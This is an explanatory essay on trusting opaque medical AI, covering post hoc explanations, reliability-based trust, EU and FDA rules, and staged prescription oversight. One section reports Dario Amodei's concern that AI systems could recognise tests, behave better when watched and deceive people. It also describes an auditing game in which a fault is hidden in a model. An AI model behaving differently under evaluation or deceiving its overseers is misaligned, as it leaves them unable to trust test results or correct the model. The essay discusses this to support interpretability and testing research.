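### Do explanations added afterwards help?

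Most hospitals that want explanations add them to an opaque network afterwards, for example as saliency maps. Rudin objects that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the network could replace it. If a simple rule agrees with the network for 90% of patients, it describes the network wrongly for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know who they are.

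Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT shares this objection but not Rudin's remedy. MIT CSAIL quotes her warning that explanations make both experts and non-experts overconfident in a program's advice. *The AI/ML Wars* (Mayo, 2022) reports that Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 for thoroughly testing programs on many different populations instead. They gave the example of paracetamol. Experts still dispute how it works, but many randomised trials have confirmed its safety and benefits. Mayo also quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who call explanations added afterwards "fool's gold" and want regulators to ask how a program performs "in the hands of its intended users".

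Some experiments support the critics. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites one study in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones, and another in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the habit of accepting a program's answer without checking it. Sánchez adds that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

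But Hatherley and colleagues argue that such explanations are useful even when inexact, and note that doctors' accounts of their own decisions are often inexact too. They cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the program's answer. The maps helped radiologists follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest making doctors record their own judgement before they see the program's answer.

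The maps could have produced the 4.7-point improvement without describing the network correctly, simply by making radiologists look again at the right part of the lung. To test this, researchers could give another group convincing-looking maps from an untrained network. If those maps helped as much, doctors would be benefiting from the second look rather than from an explanation.

### Trust based on reliability

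Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a general defence of opaque programs. They argue that if a second program explains the first, users need a reason to trust the second, and using a third to explain it would only repeat the problem. They would instead base trust on reliability, so that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers, checks that small changes in the assumptions do not overturn the results, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

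Someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that reliably warns when a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors both believe the warning and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Making the program more accurate would not settle which doctor is right.

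The argument about a chain of explainers doesn't affect Rudin's readable models, because they don't need a second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of using AI, which is a fair worry about images but not about the pneumonia records. Durán and Jongsma also say that reliability is enough without transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient", an inconsistency that Véliz and colleagues noticed.

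Véliz and colleagues mainly reply that a reliable program can become unreliable. Suppose a program correctly learns that people in a certain postcode have more severe cancer, because a factory there releases poison. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The program still rates these patients' cancers as severe, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed them. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. A readable model would at least list the postcode among its factors, though someone would still have to connect it with the factory.

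Opaque programs also raise the question of who is responsible for a mistake. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they can't fully explain. Regina Barzilay of MIT makes the same comparison in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. But engineers can explain an MRI scanner and repair it when it fails, while nobody can do the same for a large network. The comparison shows that doctors don't need to understand every tool themselves, but it may still matter whether someone else does.

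### Systems that could behave differently in a test

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that future AI systems could recognise when they are being tested and behave better, which aspirin cannot do in a clinical trial. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that training might produce systems able to deceive people, and that their behaviour would then be poor evidence of their safety. He compares testing such a system to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Amodei thought very powerful systems might exist by 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they work.

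This argument hardly applies to a program that reads mammograms, but it weakens the case for relying on tests alone when a system acts independently on many kinds of task. Amodei hopes for an equivalent of an MRI scan that can find most faults in a model, and in 2025 he expected one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. By Amodei's estimates, the powerful systems could well arrive before the scan.

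He does not propose waiting, because he believes people can steer progress in AI but not stop it. He opposes making such scans compulsory for now, since nobody knows what a law should require. He wants companies to publish how they test their models, and he wants limits on chip exports to China to gain time. This leaves each company, including his own, to decide how well it must understand a system before using it.

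### What would settle the argument

Much of the disagreement comes from having different uses in mind. The table applies the main points of dispute to four of them.

| Use | Will future cases resemble the tests? | How soon do mistakes show? | Can anyone get a faithful explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk from records | until treatment or patients change | within weeks | yes, from a readable model |
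| Reading mammograms | until scanners or patients change | up to two years for missed cancers; perhaps never for overdiagnosis | only in part |
| Playing Go | not against an opponent who looks for weaknesses | by the end of the game | no |
| A language model acting on its own | often not | from seconds to never | only for some answers |

Tests are most trustworthy when conditions are stable and mistakes show up quickly. When mistakes stay hidden, explanations matter most, but a faithful explanation can also be hardest to get in those cases, as the mammography row shows.

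Evidence could weaken each position. London's case, and Durán and Jongsma's, would be weaker if programs that had passed good trials later harmed patients in ways that routine checks missed for years. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. A fair counterexample would be a task on which skilled teams had tried hard to build readable models, but the models still performed much worse than black boxes, even when doctors used them. Ghassemi's view would be weaker if genuine explanations regularly led to better decisions than fake ones.

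Amodei describes an experiment that could test his view. One team hid a fault in a model, and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If teams without those tools did equally well in many such contests, even when the hidden fault was deception, the case for looking inside models would be weaker.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, but these duties do not yet apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to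 set up enforcement authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though the exemption is less generous for systems intended for public authorities.

The duties themselves, such as managing risks and providing human oversight, have changed little. Raposo (2026), who considers them excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU mostly bought itself time. The duties do not require anyone to understand a network's weights. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly, and that instructions state its accuracy and known risks. The instructions must cover features that help explain the output only "where applicable". People can demand an explanation of an AI system's role in some decisions about them, but this right covers uses listed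 in the Act, not medical devices as such.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise doesn't require manufacturers to explain how a network reaches its answers. It had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024, according to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*. It cleared most of them because the manufacturer showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, which rarely requires a randomised trial. American practice therefore falls short of what London, Ghassemi and Rudin each ask for.

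US law favours explainable software in one respect. Under a 2016 act, some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA regulation if the doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA also let manufacturers seek approval for updates in advance. They have to describe the planned changes, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. *Trust in Medical AI* describes the aim as faster improvement with strict safeguards. The guidance deals with updates, but even a program that is never updated can go out of date when its patients or scanners change.

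A regulator could also loosen its checks in stages as results come in. Suppose it lets a program prescribe acne medication without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after the prescription is issued. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

How much can these checks establish? If each prescription has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of finding no dangerous ones among n patients is

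(1 − p)^n

If 3% of prescriptions were unsafe, 100 in a row would still be safe about 5% of the time. A first stage with no unsafe prescriptions would therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would not be for chemotherapy. After 500 safe prescriptions the limit falls to 0.6%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

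The calculation also assumes that the doctor recognises every dangerous prescription. If the program never asked whether a patient was pregnant, a doctor who reads only its notes might not think to ask either.
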